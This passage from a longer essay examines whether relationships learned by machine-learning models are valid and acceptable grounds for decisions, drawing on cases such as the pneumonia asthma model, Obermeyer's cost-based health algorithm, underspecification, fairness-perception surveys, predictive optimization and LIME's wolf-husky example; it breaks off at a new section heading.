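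The assumption that failed here was that patients who are very unlikely to die when treated in a hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. The original project had stated it in a 1997 paper by Cooper and colleagues, which Sullivan (2022) quotes in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*. The assumption is plausible for many patients, but records of people treated in hospitals could not show for whom it was false.

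In a talk on the same case, Caruana (2017) described a model that was trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95 on test data. Caruana's answer, given on a slide, was that the model was not safe to use unless a human expert could first understand and edit it.

### Chance, confounding and changed conditions

Some relationships a model learns are coincidences. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, the risk of death rose steeply with age and then appeared to drop after 100. The data included very few patients over 95, so the drop was probably noise. A jump at 86 was harder to interpret. Doctors may treat people over 85 differently, or the jump may also have been noise. Caruana and colleagues suggested training the model on other samples to see if the jump persisted. Testing a model on held-out data is a good way to expose coincidences that affect many people, but a mistake about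 a handful of centenarians hardly changes the model's accuracy on 4,352 patients.

Confounding is a different problem, in which a third factor influences both the feature and the outcome. For example, people with higher incomes may be more likely to install a browser and also more likely to repay a loan. The browser would then predict repayment without contributing to it. (Intensive care was not a confounder in this strict sense, because it came after the asthma and partly because of it. Statisticians would call it a mediator.)

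A confounded relationship can still be valid for prediction. Coston and colleagues point out that race is a well-established risk factor for dying of COVID-19, although nobody fully understands the causal pathways, one plausible one being access to healthcare. A lender could likewise keep using the browser to predict repayment as long as browser choice and income stayed linked. The relationship would stop holding if the lender expanded into a country where rich and poor people used the same browsers.

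Other patterns stop holding because someone starts using the model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink in the old images reflected their diagnosis. But a doctor who wants the model's help with a diagnosis will not have drawn the marks yet. Similarly, the asthma pattern stops holding because acting on the prediction changes the care. The browser pattern could stop holding once applicants hear about the 30 points.

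The people in the records may also differ from the people the model will assess. A lender has repayment records only for people who got a loan. Suppose its loan officers used to refuse anyone with two missed payments unless they saw a special strength, such as a wealthy guarantor. Borrowers in the records who had two missed payments will then have repaid unusually well, and a model trained on those records will underestimate how strongly missed payments predict default among applicants in general. Testing the model on held-out loans will not reveal this error, because the same officers selected those borrowers too. Coston and colleagues note that almost every model has some such mismatch, if only because the records are from the past and the predictions are about the future, so they think the important question is how large the mismatch is.

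### When the target variable measures the wrong thing

A model can also predict its target variable very well even when the target is a poor measure of what matters. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains this with two terms from the social sciences. A construct is something people care about but cannot observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care. An operationalization is the way they choose to measure it. Researchers and developers often treat the two as the same, which makes any mismatch between them hard to see.

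One such mismatch affected millions of American patients. Health systems use commercial models to find people with complex medical needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied a widely used model that predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

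Checking the model's accuracy would not have exposed this. Two equally ill patients might cost $10,000 and $6,000 next year because the second lives far from any specialist. A model could predict both costs exactly, but a program that admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 would help only the first patient. Comparing accuracy by race would not have exposed the problem either, since models in this setting predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025).

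Jacobs and Wallach collected tests that social scientists use to find such mismatches. The table applies five of them to the cost model.

| Test | What it asks | Result for predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people generally cost more |
| Content validity | Does the measure capture the construct, and only that? | No, cost also reflects access to care |
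| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with established measures of the same construct? | Agreement with another cost-based score would prove little |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores pick up something they should not? | Yes, few of the selected patients were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related facts that the model did not use? | Not reliably, since patients with equal scores differed in health by race |

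Jacobs and Wallach stress that predictive validity, despite its name, is different from accuracy on held-out data. A held-out test would compare predicted costs with actual costs, but to test predictive validity, Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare predicted costs with the patients' health.

A stand-in can also do well on this test. Coston and colleagues cite research on a child-welfare tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Children it scored as high-risk were later more likely to need emergency or hospital treatment for an injury. The researchers took this as evidence that removal from home is a reasonable stand-in for harm.

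The 2025 study proposes a way to compare possible target variables before anyone builds a full model. It tested the method on 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, comparing total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. It reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased of the three. Such a method can help choose among the outcomes already in the records, but someone still has to think of recording the right one.

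### Why accuracy cannot choose between equally accurate models

Suppose almost everyone in the lender's records who installed a browser also had a paid email address. One score gives 30 points for the browser, and another gives 30 points for the email address instead. If the two features differ in only 40 of the 2,000 held-out loans, the scores can differ on at most 40 of them, so their accuracy can differ by at most 2 percentage points. But only the first score would give the 30 points to a new applicant who installed a browser and has a free email account.

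Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. D'Amour and colleagues studied a closely related problem they call underspecification, in which a training procedure could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The model it returns can then depend on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers the computer starts from.

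Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Let *β* be the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and *D* the average number of days that they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

*β* − 1/*D*

Data from the first weeks reveal this difference but not the two numbers behind it. For instance, *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well. In this model, the largest share of the population that is infected at one time is

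1 − (1 + ln *βD*) / *βD*

This comes to about 30 percent for the first pair of numbers and 4.5 percent for the second. In a city of a million people, the peak would be either 300,000 infections or 45,000. Epidemiologists choose between the two pairs using other evidence, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants belong to clusters whose members nearly always occur together, so each model used a different selection from the same clusters. All the models performed about equally well on British test data. Their performance varied much more on people whom the researchers classed as non-British, and a model's result on the British data was a poor guide to its result on this group (the rank correlation was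 0.135, where 1 means identical rankings).

In another experiment, researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Each version judged how similar two sentences were, and some relied far more than others on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do. The correlation between their judgments and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate versions were only slightly more likely to rely on gender (a rank correlation of 0.21), so picking the most accurate version would have given developers little control over how much it relied on stereotypes.

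On records from those hospitals, a model that ignores the asthma pattern will be less accurate than one that uses it. When a problem is underspecified, by contrast, many models are equally accurate. A sound one may be among them, and developers may be able to insist on it without losing accuracy, but they need to know what to insist on. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) similarly concludes that developers facing an underspecified problem need information about the task beyond what the training data contain.

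### Whether causal models would solve the problem

One remedy would be to let models use only causal relationships, in which changing the feature would change the outcome. An advantage is that applicants who changed a feature to raise their scores would also change the outcome. For example, if installing a browser made people more likely to repay, a lender would not need to worry about applicants installing one for the points, because doing so would make them better borrowers.

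The asthma pattern, however, was causal. Doctors sent patients to intensive care because they had asthma, and the care saved lives. If the two groups in the invented example are otherwise alike, having asthma lowered a patient's risk of death in those hospitals by 3.6 percentage points. But the hospital needs to know what will happen to a patient with ordinary care, and knowing that asthma affected the risk is not enough to tell it that. Coston and colleagues call this a counterfactual prediction, because it concerns the outcome under a particular decision, which may differ from the one doctors made in the past. In the example, the risk of death with ordinary care is 25 percent for asthmatics and 12.5 percent for the others, so asthmatics should be first in line for intensive care.

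Those figures are right only if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of care and the chance of death. If doctors kept only the mildest asthma cases in ordinary care, the true risk for the rest would be higher than 25 percent. Coston and colleagues explain that developers can train a counterfactual model when the records contain all these factors. When some are missing, developers may only be able to calculate a range. They cannot tell from the records whether anything is missing. A randomized experiment could avoid this problem, but Caruana and colleagues note that varying patients' care just to collect better data is usually unethical.

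Requiring every feature to be a direct cause would also exclude useful predictors, such as race in the COVID-19 example. Coston and colleagues require only a plausible causal path, direct or indirect, between the feature and the target. By this standard, they consider predicting criminality from photographs of faces invalid, because a large body of research has discredited the idea that faces reveal character.

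Even a relationship known to be causal may make no sense to anyone. If a lender picked half of its new borrowers at random, had them install a different browser, and found over enough repetitions that they repaid more often, it would have excellent evidence that the browser matters but still no idea why. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the relationship would be causal and nonintuitive. A real case occurred in 1847, when the physician Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Many doctors rejected the finding, partly because nobody could yet explain it, when they should have judged it by the death rates.

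### Evidence from outside the model

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan asks when scientists can learn about the world from a model they cannot fully follow. Sullivan identifies the main obstacle as link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. She argues that this outside evidence matters more than being able to see how the model works.

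Sullivan compares three equally opaque neural networks. One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so the link is strong, at least for the mostly white patients whose photographs the network learned from.

Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records, did poorly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected that the frequency of diabetes tests did not help the network predict the disease because doctors do these tests at routine check-ups. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and regards the link as uncertain.

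The link is weakest for a network that guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly told which was which 91 percent of the time. Its developers presented this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and orientation. But they acknowledged that the network also picked up on grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones, so its accuracy did little to support the theory.

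Sullivan thinks that without outside evidence, such a model can show only how something might work. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that even this overstates what the models explain. Jensen argues that machine-learning models already have a link to the world, because they summarize real data, but that scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind the patterns. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty. The pneumonia case fits this description well. The data supported a real link between asthma and survival, but the researchers needed to know that intensive care had produced it.

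Someone deciding whether to use a model has to do much the same work on either view, because the missing evidence has to come from outside the model. But the pneumonia researchers only knew to investigate asthma because they could read one of the models. With only a neural network that had learned the same pattern, they would have had no particular reason to ask how hospitals treated asthmatics. Sullivan partly allows for this, accepting that people need to know which broad features a model relies on, though not every detail of its calculations.

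### Making the case for a model

Jacobs and Wallach describe validity as a matter of degree, and say people have to support claims of validity with argument and evidence. Coston and colleagues sketched a list of questions to help developers make that case before they build or deploy a model. One question is what the developers would ask an oracle that could answer anything about the future. For a child-welfare hotline, they might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year.

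The developers then compare that answer with the outcomes in their records, such as another call about the same child. A neighbor may call again when nothing is wrong, and a child may suffer without anyone calling. People are also more likely to report poor families and families of color, whatever the actual risk. In response to further questions, the developers give evidence that each feature plausibly raises or lowers the risk, and describe how the families in the records differ from those the model will assess. Coston and colleagues offered these questions as an outline, and left the more detailed ones to later work with the people who would have to answer them.

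*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade the output of other systems. The grade is a proxy for quality, much as cost was a proxy for need.

The lender would ask the oracle whether an applicant will repay if they get the loan. The lender's records show this only for people it approved, and only from before anyone knew that installing a browser earned points. Unlike a hospital, a lender can experiment fairly cheaply. It could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse based on their scores, wait a year, and check whether those with an installed browser still repay more often.

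## Whether it is acceptable to decide on these grounds

Suppose the lender runs that experiment, and a year later the applicants who installed a browser have repaid more often. A rejected applicant could accept this evidence and still say that nobody should be refused a loan over a browser.

That complaint is about acceptability, which is a separate question from validity. Making an important decision on an invalid basis is usually wrong too, but better evidence would fix that.

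### Four combinations

A basis for a decision can be valid without being acceptable, and the other way round. The examples in the top row of the table come from Sullivan.

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Choosing a drug because it worked for the patient's identical twin | Lengthening a sentence because the offender's identical twin reoffended |
| Invalid | Taking asthma as a sign that a pneumonia patient is safe at home | Taking the shape of a face as a sign of criminality |

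Identical twins resemble each other in many ways, so what happened to one is evidence about the other. A doctor may use that evidence, but Sullivan points out that a judge may not, because the offender can reply that the sentence should depend on what they did themselves. In the bottom row, no patient would mind a doctor considering their asthma, and the only problem is that the relationship fails once the patient is at home. Faces fail on both counts, since they don't reveal character, and even if they did, it would be hard to justify holding a face against someone.

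More data can move an example between the rows, as the lender's experiment did for the browser, but not between the columns.

Sullivan also has a more realistic pair, in which two models use a person's zip code. One estimates the risk of cancer, and the area contains an old toxic waste site. The other estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and the police make many arrests in the area. The first is a fine reason for extra screening. Sullivan doesn't think that a judge deciding on parole must ignore the second, but a statistic about the neighborhood cannot be the whole justification for keeping a particular person in prison. (Its validity is doubtful too, if the arrests partly reflect where the police patrol.)

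Philosophers have proposed general tests for which grounds are acceptable. Under the Reasonable Endorsement Test in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), an action is permissible only if it would be allowed by principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. Most borrowers could endorse a principle that lets lenders consider missed payments, but someone who applies for loans on a library computer, where they can't install anything, has a reason to reject one that lets lenders consider which browser an applicant uses. People can still disagree about what is reasonable, and in practice they argue about particular features.

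### Why people object to a feature

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) drew on law and philosophy to collect reasons for objecting to the use of a feature. They illustrated these reasons with questions from COMPAS, a commercial tool that helps American judges decide on bail by predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime.

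People may object to a model's use of a feature because they consider it irrelevant to the decision. COMPAS asks about a defendant's usual grades in high school, and many people would say that grades have no bearing on bail. They might still object after seeing a correlation, as drivers do when an insurer raises their premium because of their credit history.

Another ground for objection is that people can't control some of the features used. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about whether the defendant's father or mother was ever arrested. Luck egalitarians, who hold that people should answer for their choices but not for circumstances they didn't choose, would object to using the answer. Taken alone, this ground rules out too much, because nobody chooses their age or their asthma either. It also conflicts with validity, since the features people can change most easily, such as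 their browser, often stop being predictive once people know the rule.

Privacy is a different kind of objection because it concerns how the decision-maker learned something. COMPAS asks about juvenile drug use. A truthful answer might be quite predictive, but so might evidence from an illegal search, which American courts exclude.

A feature may also be a proxy for a protected group. In a segregated city, a person's neighborhood predicts their race fairly well, so a model that uses neighborhood may in effect use race, even if race isn't one of its inputs. Almost every feature correlates slightly with race, so a useful test is whether neighborhood still predicts default among people of the same race. If it doesn't, it predicted default only as a proxy for race. Anti-discrimination law restricts some uses of proxies, but the moral objection doesn't depend on the law.

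Finally, a feature may owe its predictive power to a past injustice. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about how many of the defendant's friends have ever been arrested. Where police have arrested people freely for decades, a law-abiding person will have more friends who have been arrested than an equally law-abiding person elsewhere. If courts then detain more people from that area, their friends will have worse answers to the same question. Evidence that the feature predicts well does not answer this objection, because the injustice may be why it predicts well.

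### Which features people think are fair

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 576 Americans in September and October 2017 to find out how they apply such grounds. They told participants that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide whom to release on bail, and that the program took a certain kind of information into account. For each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects, participants rated on a seven-point scale how fair it was to use it.

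The participants were 196 Mechanical Turk workers and 380 people whom a survey firm recruited to resemble the American population. The table shows the Mechanical Turk workers' ratings, excluding neutral ones. The other group ranked the features similarly but agreed less.

| Information | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
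| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighborhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behavior at school | 21% | 71% |

None of the ten is race or sex, yet more than half of the workers rated five of them unfair.

Participants also rated each feature on eight properties: whether the information is reliable, relevant, private and under the person's control, whether it can cause the person to break bail, whether using it can start a vicious cycle or harm a protected group, and whether belonging to such a group can cause the feature. A simple statistical model that used only these ratings, with the same weights for everyone, correctly predicted 88 percent of the time whether a Mechanical Turk worker would call a feature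 fair. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people weigh the properties in much the same way and disagree mainly about which features have them. Participants disagreed most about causes, such as whether a bad neighborhood leads people to break bail.

Relevance had the largest effect on fairness ratings. Each extra point for relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" rating by 2.47, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of that rating to 71 percent. An extra point for control multiplied the odds by 1.18, and an extra point for causing a vicious cycle multiplied them by 0.84. The two properties concerning discrimination had no significant effect.

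*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021) repeated the study and extended it to child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. The surveys included 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers in total. The eight properties again predicted the fairness ratings, with 78 percent accuracy for unemployment aid, 83 percent for bail and 88 percent for loans. A model trained on one kind of decision worked about as well on the others.

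But relevance alone often predicted the ratings as well as all eight properties together. Albach suspected that some people had read "relevant" as another word for "fair", which would make the result circular. A new survey therefore asked whether the feature would make decisions more accurate. Predictions became somewhat worse in most of the six areas, so the suspicion was probably right for some participants. Even so, in most areas this one answer predicted fairness ratings better than any combination of the other seven. (There were exceptions. For hospital care, for example, accuracy was no longer the best predictor when Albach left out the white participants.)

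People seem to call a feature acceptable mostly when they think it is valid. However, each participant gave both opinions in the same survey, and someone who dislikes a feature may be reluctant to admit that it works. In an earlier experiment, which Albach describes, Grgić-Hlača and others instead told participants how a feature affected the predictions. Slightly more of them called a feature fair after learning that it made predictions more accurate, and notably fewer did after learning that it made Black people more likely to be rated high-risk. So people do care about disparities when they know about them, even though the 2018 survey found no significant effect.

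In a later study, *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) asked 329 Americans how fair it is to use each of eight features in bail decisions. The features this time included race, gender and age, which participants rated as unfair. Conservatives rated features as fairer than liberals did, with a gap of about one point on a seven-point scale between the extremes, but both groups ranked the features in nearly the same order. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile offenses 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than people who hadn't. A court that polled the public would hear mostly from people who have never attended one, and in any case a majority can be wrong about what is permissible.

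### When arbitrariness matters

People also complain that a rule like the one about browsers is arbitrary. In their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan treat this as a question of legitimacy, or whether an institution is justified in using such a system at all. Even if a parole model made equally few mistakes about every racial group, people could still question whether a model should have any say in parole. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) cites their warning that people who discuss a system's fairness before its legitimacy tacitly endorse the power of whoever runs it.

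Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish two ways a decision can be arbitrary. It may be inconsistent, as when a loan officer is generous before lunch and strict afterward, or it may follow a rule that has no good reason behind it, however consistently the officer applies it. The invented score is consistent, since the same facts always produce the same total, but that doesn't justify the 30 points for a browser.

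Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrariness is usually not a moral problem in itself. If a café owner hires whoever has the neatest handwriting, the other applicants can try the café next door. It becomes a moral problem when many institutions use the same model, or models trained on the same data, because the same people may then be rejected everywhere.

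Suppose five lenders each refuse 10 percent of the applicants who would have repaid, and a million such applicants try all five. If the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, about 10 of these applicants would get no loan. If all five lenders use the same model, 100,000 would get none. Each lender makes the same number of mistakes either way, so a regulator who examined the lenders one at a time would see no difference.

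Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness to decisions so that the same people do not always lose. Lenders could also use different models from one another, often with little loss of accuracy, because many models can be equally accurate. But these remedies are for arbitrary exclusion. If every lender refuses someone for four missed payments, that person is just as shut out. Those refusals are not arbitrary, so any objection to them needs a different reason.

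### Whether people are owed an explanation

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people living under institutions they did not choose and cannot easily leave have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which requires being able to act on the rules in advance and challenge decisions afterward. She argues that this interest is important enough to ground a right to an explanation of both how the rules led to a decision and what justifies having those rules.

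Knowing the formula for the invented score is enough for some kinds of self-advocacy. An applicant can wait another year at the same address before applying, or show that the lender recorded a missed payment by mistake. But an applicant who wants to argue that their choice of browser should not count needs to know why the lender counts it, and the lender may be able to offer only a correlation.

One objection is that people who can act on a rule can also game it. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, note that people commonly try to raise their credit scores in ways that don't make them better at repaying, such as getting store credit cards. This makes the scores less accurate and favors people who know the tricks. Vredenburgh thinks the drawbacks of a right to explanation are tolerable. That seems right for missed payments, because people improve on that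 feature by paying on time. It is less clear for the browser, because people who learn that it matters could switch browsers, and it might then stop predicting repayment.

### One prediction, two uses

Some objections would remain even if everyone approved of every feature. Imagine two lenders that use the same valid model, which gives an applicant a 10 percent chance of default. Each lends $1,000 for a year. Assume for simplicity that a lender loses all of it if the borrower defaults. To break even, a lender must charge about 11 percent interest, because 0.9 × $1,111 is about $1,000.

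One lender charges 12 percent. Its expected profit is

0.9 × $1,120 − $1,000 = $8

The other has noticed that people with this level of risk get few offers and often accept bad ones. It charges 60 percent, for an expected profit of

0.9 × $1,600 − $1,000 = $440

The higher payments may cause some borrowers to default. But even if that raised the default rate to 25 percent, the second lender would still expect to make $200 per loan. It uses an accurate prediction to find people to overcharge. An auditor could read the whole model, approve each feature and confirm each relationship without learning which of the two lenders owned it.

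Similarly, if a model predicts that a criminal defendant will miss a court date, the court can keep the defendant in jail or help them attend the hearing. Whether the defendant can reasonably complain depends largely on which the court does.

### An objection to a whole class of uses

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that one class of uses is suspect regardless of which features the model uses. They call this class predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. It includes models that predict which applicants will default, but not software that applies handwritten rules for welfare benefits or models that grade essays by imitating human graders.

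Wang and colleagues describe a fictional state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents fall at first. But the model favors applicants from wealthy neighborhoods, some families move there to get a license, and rejected teenagers cannot find out what they did wrong. Wang and colleagues think that most real applications are no better and that people have simply grown used to them.

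They make seven objections. Three are that poor target variables, unrepresentative records and gaming can each make a relationship invalid. The other four are less familiar.

A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may correctly predict that two students will drop out, when one is failing and the other is moving to another city. Tutoring can help only the student who is failing, and the college cannot identify that student from the prediction alone.

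Many social outcomes are also hard to predict. In one study that Wang and colleagues cite, COMPAS did no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple model with two features nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137.

Errors can fall unequally on different groups even when a score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose a lender rates two groups of 1,000 borrowers, and in each group half of those rated high-risk default, as do a tenth of those rated low-risk. In the first group 500 people are rated high-risk, and in the second 100 are. If the lender refuses everyone rated high-risk, it will turn away 250 of the 700 people in the first group who would have repaid, or 36 percent. In the second group it will turn away 50 of 860, or 6 percent. When groups default at different rates and predictions are imperfect, no technical adjustment can make every such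 measure equal at once.

The last objection is that automation saves much less money than it was supposed to, because people need a way to contest mistakes. This requires explanations, access to their data and staff to review appeals.

Wang and colleagues checked the seven objections against eight real systems, including COMPAS and the lender Upstart, and reported at least partial evidence for every objection in every system. The evidence was concrete in 22 of the 56 pairings of objection and system. In the other 34 it was circumstantial, came from a similar system or rested on their own analysis, partly because the companies disclose so little. For Upstart, they had concrete evidence for only one objection, the limits of prediction. In their 2023 draft they concluded that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate" and that developers therefore have to justify each use. In the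 abstract of the version published in 2024, they wrote that predictive optimization fails on its own terms.

Wang and colleagues discuss two defenses of prediction. Johnson and Zhang argue that bureaucratic rules, the alternative to prediction, often have vague goals, use crude categories and go untested. Kleinberg and others argue that many decisions need only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, needs to know only whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case like the umbrella. Lending isn't one, because the interest rate the lender sets affects whether the borrower repays.

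The question of whether the alternatives are any better is harder to dismiss. A loan officer also judges applicants by experience with past borrowers, can also be wrong more often about some groups, and may not know the real reasons for a decision. Wang and colleagues accept that a system could be legitimate if every alternative had serious harms of its own. They also accept that the stakes matter, since a travel agency that predicts who might want a vacation fits their definition and does little harm. For scarce opportunities, they suggest a partial lottery as one alternative, picking at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. If lenders with limited funds did this, no applicant who met the standard would be refused by every lender because of the browser they used.

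## Intuition as the link between a description and a judgment

Collecting outside evidence about a relationship and working out whether it is fair to use both take time, so people who read a model's rules mostly just ask whether the rules make sense to them. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued that interpretability at least lets people discuss whether a model should rely on the features it does, which they cannot do if the model is uninterpretable. Selbst and Barocas, who quote Kim, think that people in such discussions rely mostly on intuition, usually without acknowledging it. By intuition they mean common sense and, for specialists, a feel for what is plausible in their field.

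The reasoning behind the shortcut goes roughly like this:

1. A description of a model shows what its rules are.
2. The people who read it already know something about the subject.
3. A rule that clashes with what they know is probably faulty, and a rule that fits is probably sound.
4. Therefore, people who have the description can evaluate the model.

Much of this is right. A model is based only on its training data, while its readers can draw on everything else they have learned, which is how researchers caught the asthma rule in the pneumonia data. But in the examples people usually give, every step works unusually well.

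### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016), which introduced a post-hoc method called LIME. To explain one prediction, LIME varies the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. For a photograph, it shows which parts contributed most to the prediction. The researchers applied it to a model that distinguished wolves from huskies, and the explanations showed that the model relied on snow in the background.

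The researchers built this flaw into the model on purpose, though Selbst and Barocas describe it as a discovery about a deep-learning model. The researchers hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of one of Google's neural networks. On 60 more photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

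"Why Should I Trust You?" reports an experiment on whether people would notice that a model was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the model's predictions without explanations. The model got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At this point, 10 students trusted the model to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or the background as something it might be using, though everyone suggested other patterns as well. After the students saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted the model, and 25 mentioned the snow.

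Some of the change may have come from looking at the photographs a second time, since no group looked twice without explanations. The students never saw explanations of a sound model, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have recognized a sound model.

Two other experiments in the paper are better evidence for the shortcut because they used a flaw that nobody had planted. Researchers often train models on a standard collection of newsgroup posts, for example to sort posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and such models learn to rely on authors' names and on information in the message headers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one that classified 94.0 percent of held-out posts correctly but only 57.3 percent of web pages on the same two subjects. After they removed many of the misleading features from the training data, a second model scored 88.6 percent on the posts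 and 69.0 percent on the web pages. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the first model, but most of the Mechanical Turk workers who compared explanations of the two picked the second, which did better on the web pages.

Other workers then improved the worse model by deleting words they thought were unrelated to the subject. After three rounds of deleting and retraining, totaling under 11 minutes of work, the model did much better on the web pages. The workers largely agreed on what to delete, since at least half of them picked 174 of the same words, out of about 200 deleted. They knew nothing about machine learning and relied on a rough sense of which words have to do with religion.

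### What makes the snow example persuasive

Selbst and Barocas give three reasons why the example is so compelling. People can recognize snow when an explanation points to it. Snow is obviously not part of what makes an animal a wolf. And everyone can tell a story about how the mistake came about, namely that wolves tend to live in snowy places, so photographs of them often include snow.

The story is false for this model. The wolves had snow behind them because the researchers picked those photographs. Selbst and Barocas, who warned that the story might not be true, admitted in a footnote that they had disagreed about which animal was in the snow until they looked it up. Huskies pull sleds, so it would also seem natural for them to be in the snow, and Selbst and Barocas concluded that the story would have been just as convincing the other way round.

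The students' verdict on the model was correct anyway, because it relied on their knowledge of what a wolf is. Snow would be a bad way to recognize a wolf no matter how the pattern got into the data. People who lack that kind of knowledge can rely only on the story.

### When intuition gives no verdict

Doctors expect asthma to make pneumonia worse, so a model that treats it as protective is counterintuitive. The conflict is uncomfortable but useful, because doctors can use it to decide what to investigate. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had relied on skin cancer instead. Doctors have no expectation about how skin cancer affects pneumonia, so the relationship would neither contradict nor fit medical knowledge. It would be wrong to dismiss the pattern as an accident of the data, but even an expert could not explain it. Such a relationship is nonintuitive, and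 the third step of the argument does not cover it.

When people can't explain a relationship in a model, they have to fall back on a default instead of judging the relationship itself. Computer scientists who inspect models for obvious errors tend to leave the relationship in, while some legal scholars would forbid it until someone can explain it.

Kim discussed the finding that people who install their own browser stay longer in their jobs. Kim thought that either some unobserved factor explained the pattern or it was "entirely coincidental", and that people could tell which by seeing whether anyone could give a sensible account of it. Selbst and Barocas object that a hidden factor can be real even if nobody can think of it. New data are a better test for coincidence, because a real pattern is usually more likely than a coincidence to persist in the next 50,000 employees, whether or not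 anyone understands it.

New data would not settle whether it is acceptable for an employer to judge applicants by their browser, and the missing explanation matters more for this question. People who install browsers may be more diligent, or they may just be more likely to own a computer, in which case an employer who favors them is favoring people with more money. The objection to using the browser is much stronger in the second case, but the correlation looks the same in both.

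Even when a rule clashes with what people know, the clash may be weak evidence of a fault. Suppose a model uses 100 relationships, of which 10 are faulty, and an expert finds 9 of those 10 strange. If the expert also finds 9 of the 90 sound ones strange, half of the strange relationships are faulty. Selbst and Barocas point out that much of the value of machine learning lies in finding patterns people have missed, but a model that is good at this will contain more sound relationships that look strange. If 36 of the sound relationships look strange, only a fifth of the strange ones are faulty, and an expert who rejected them all would lose 36 sound relationships to remove 9 faulty ones.

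A rule can also fit what people know and still be wrong. The apartment-pricing formula was consistent with the common knowledge that bathrooms make a home more valuable, but it badly overpriced apartments with too many bathrooms.

### A person's sex in a photograph of the eye

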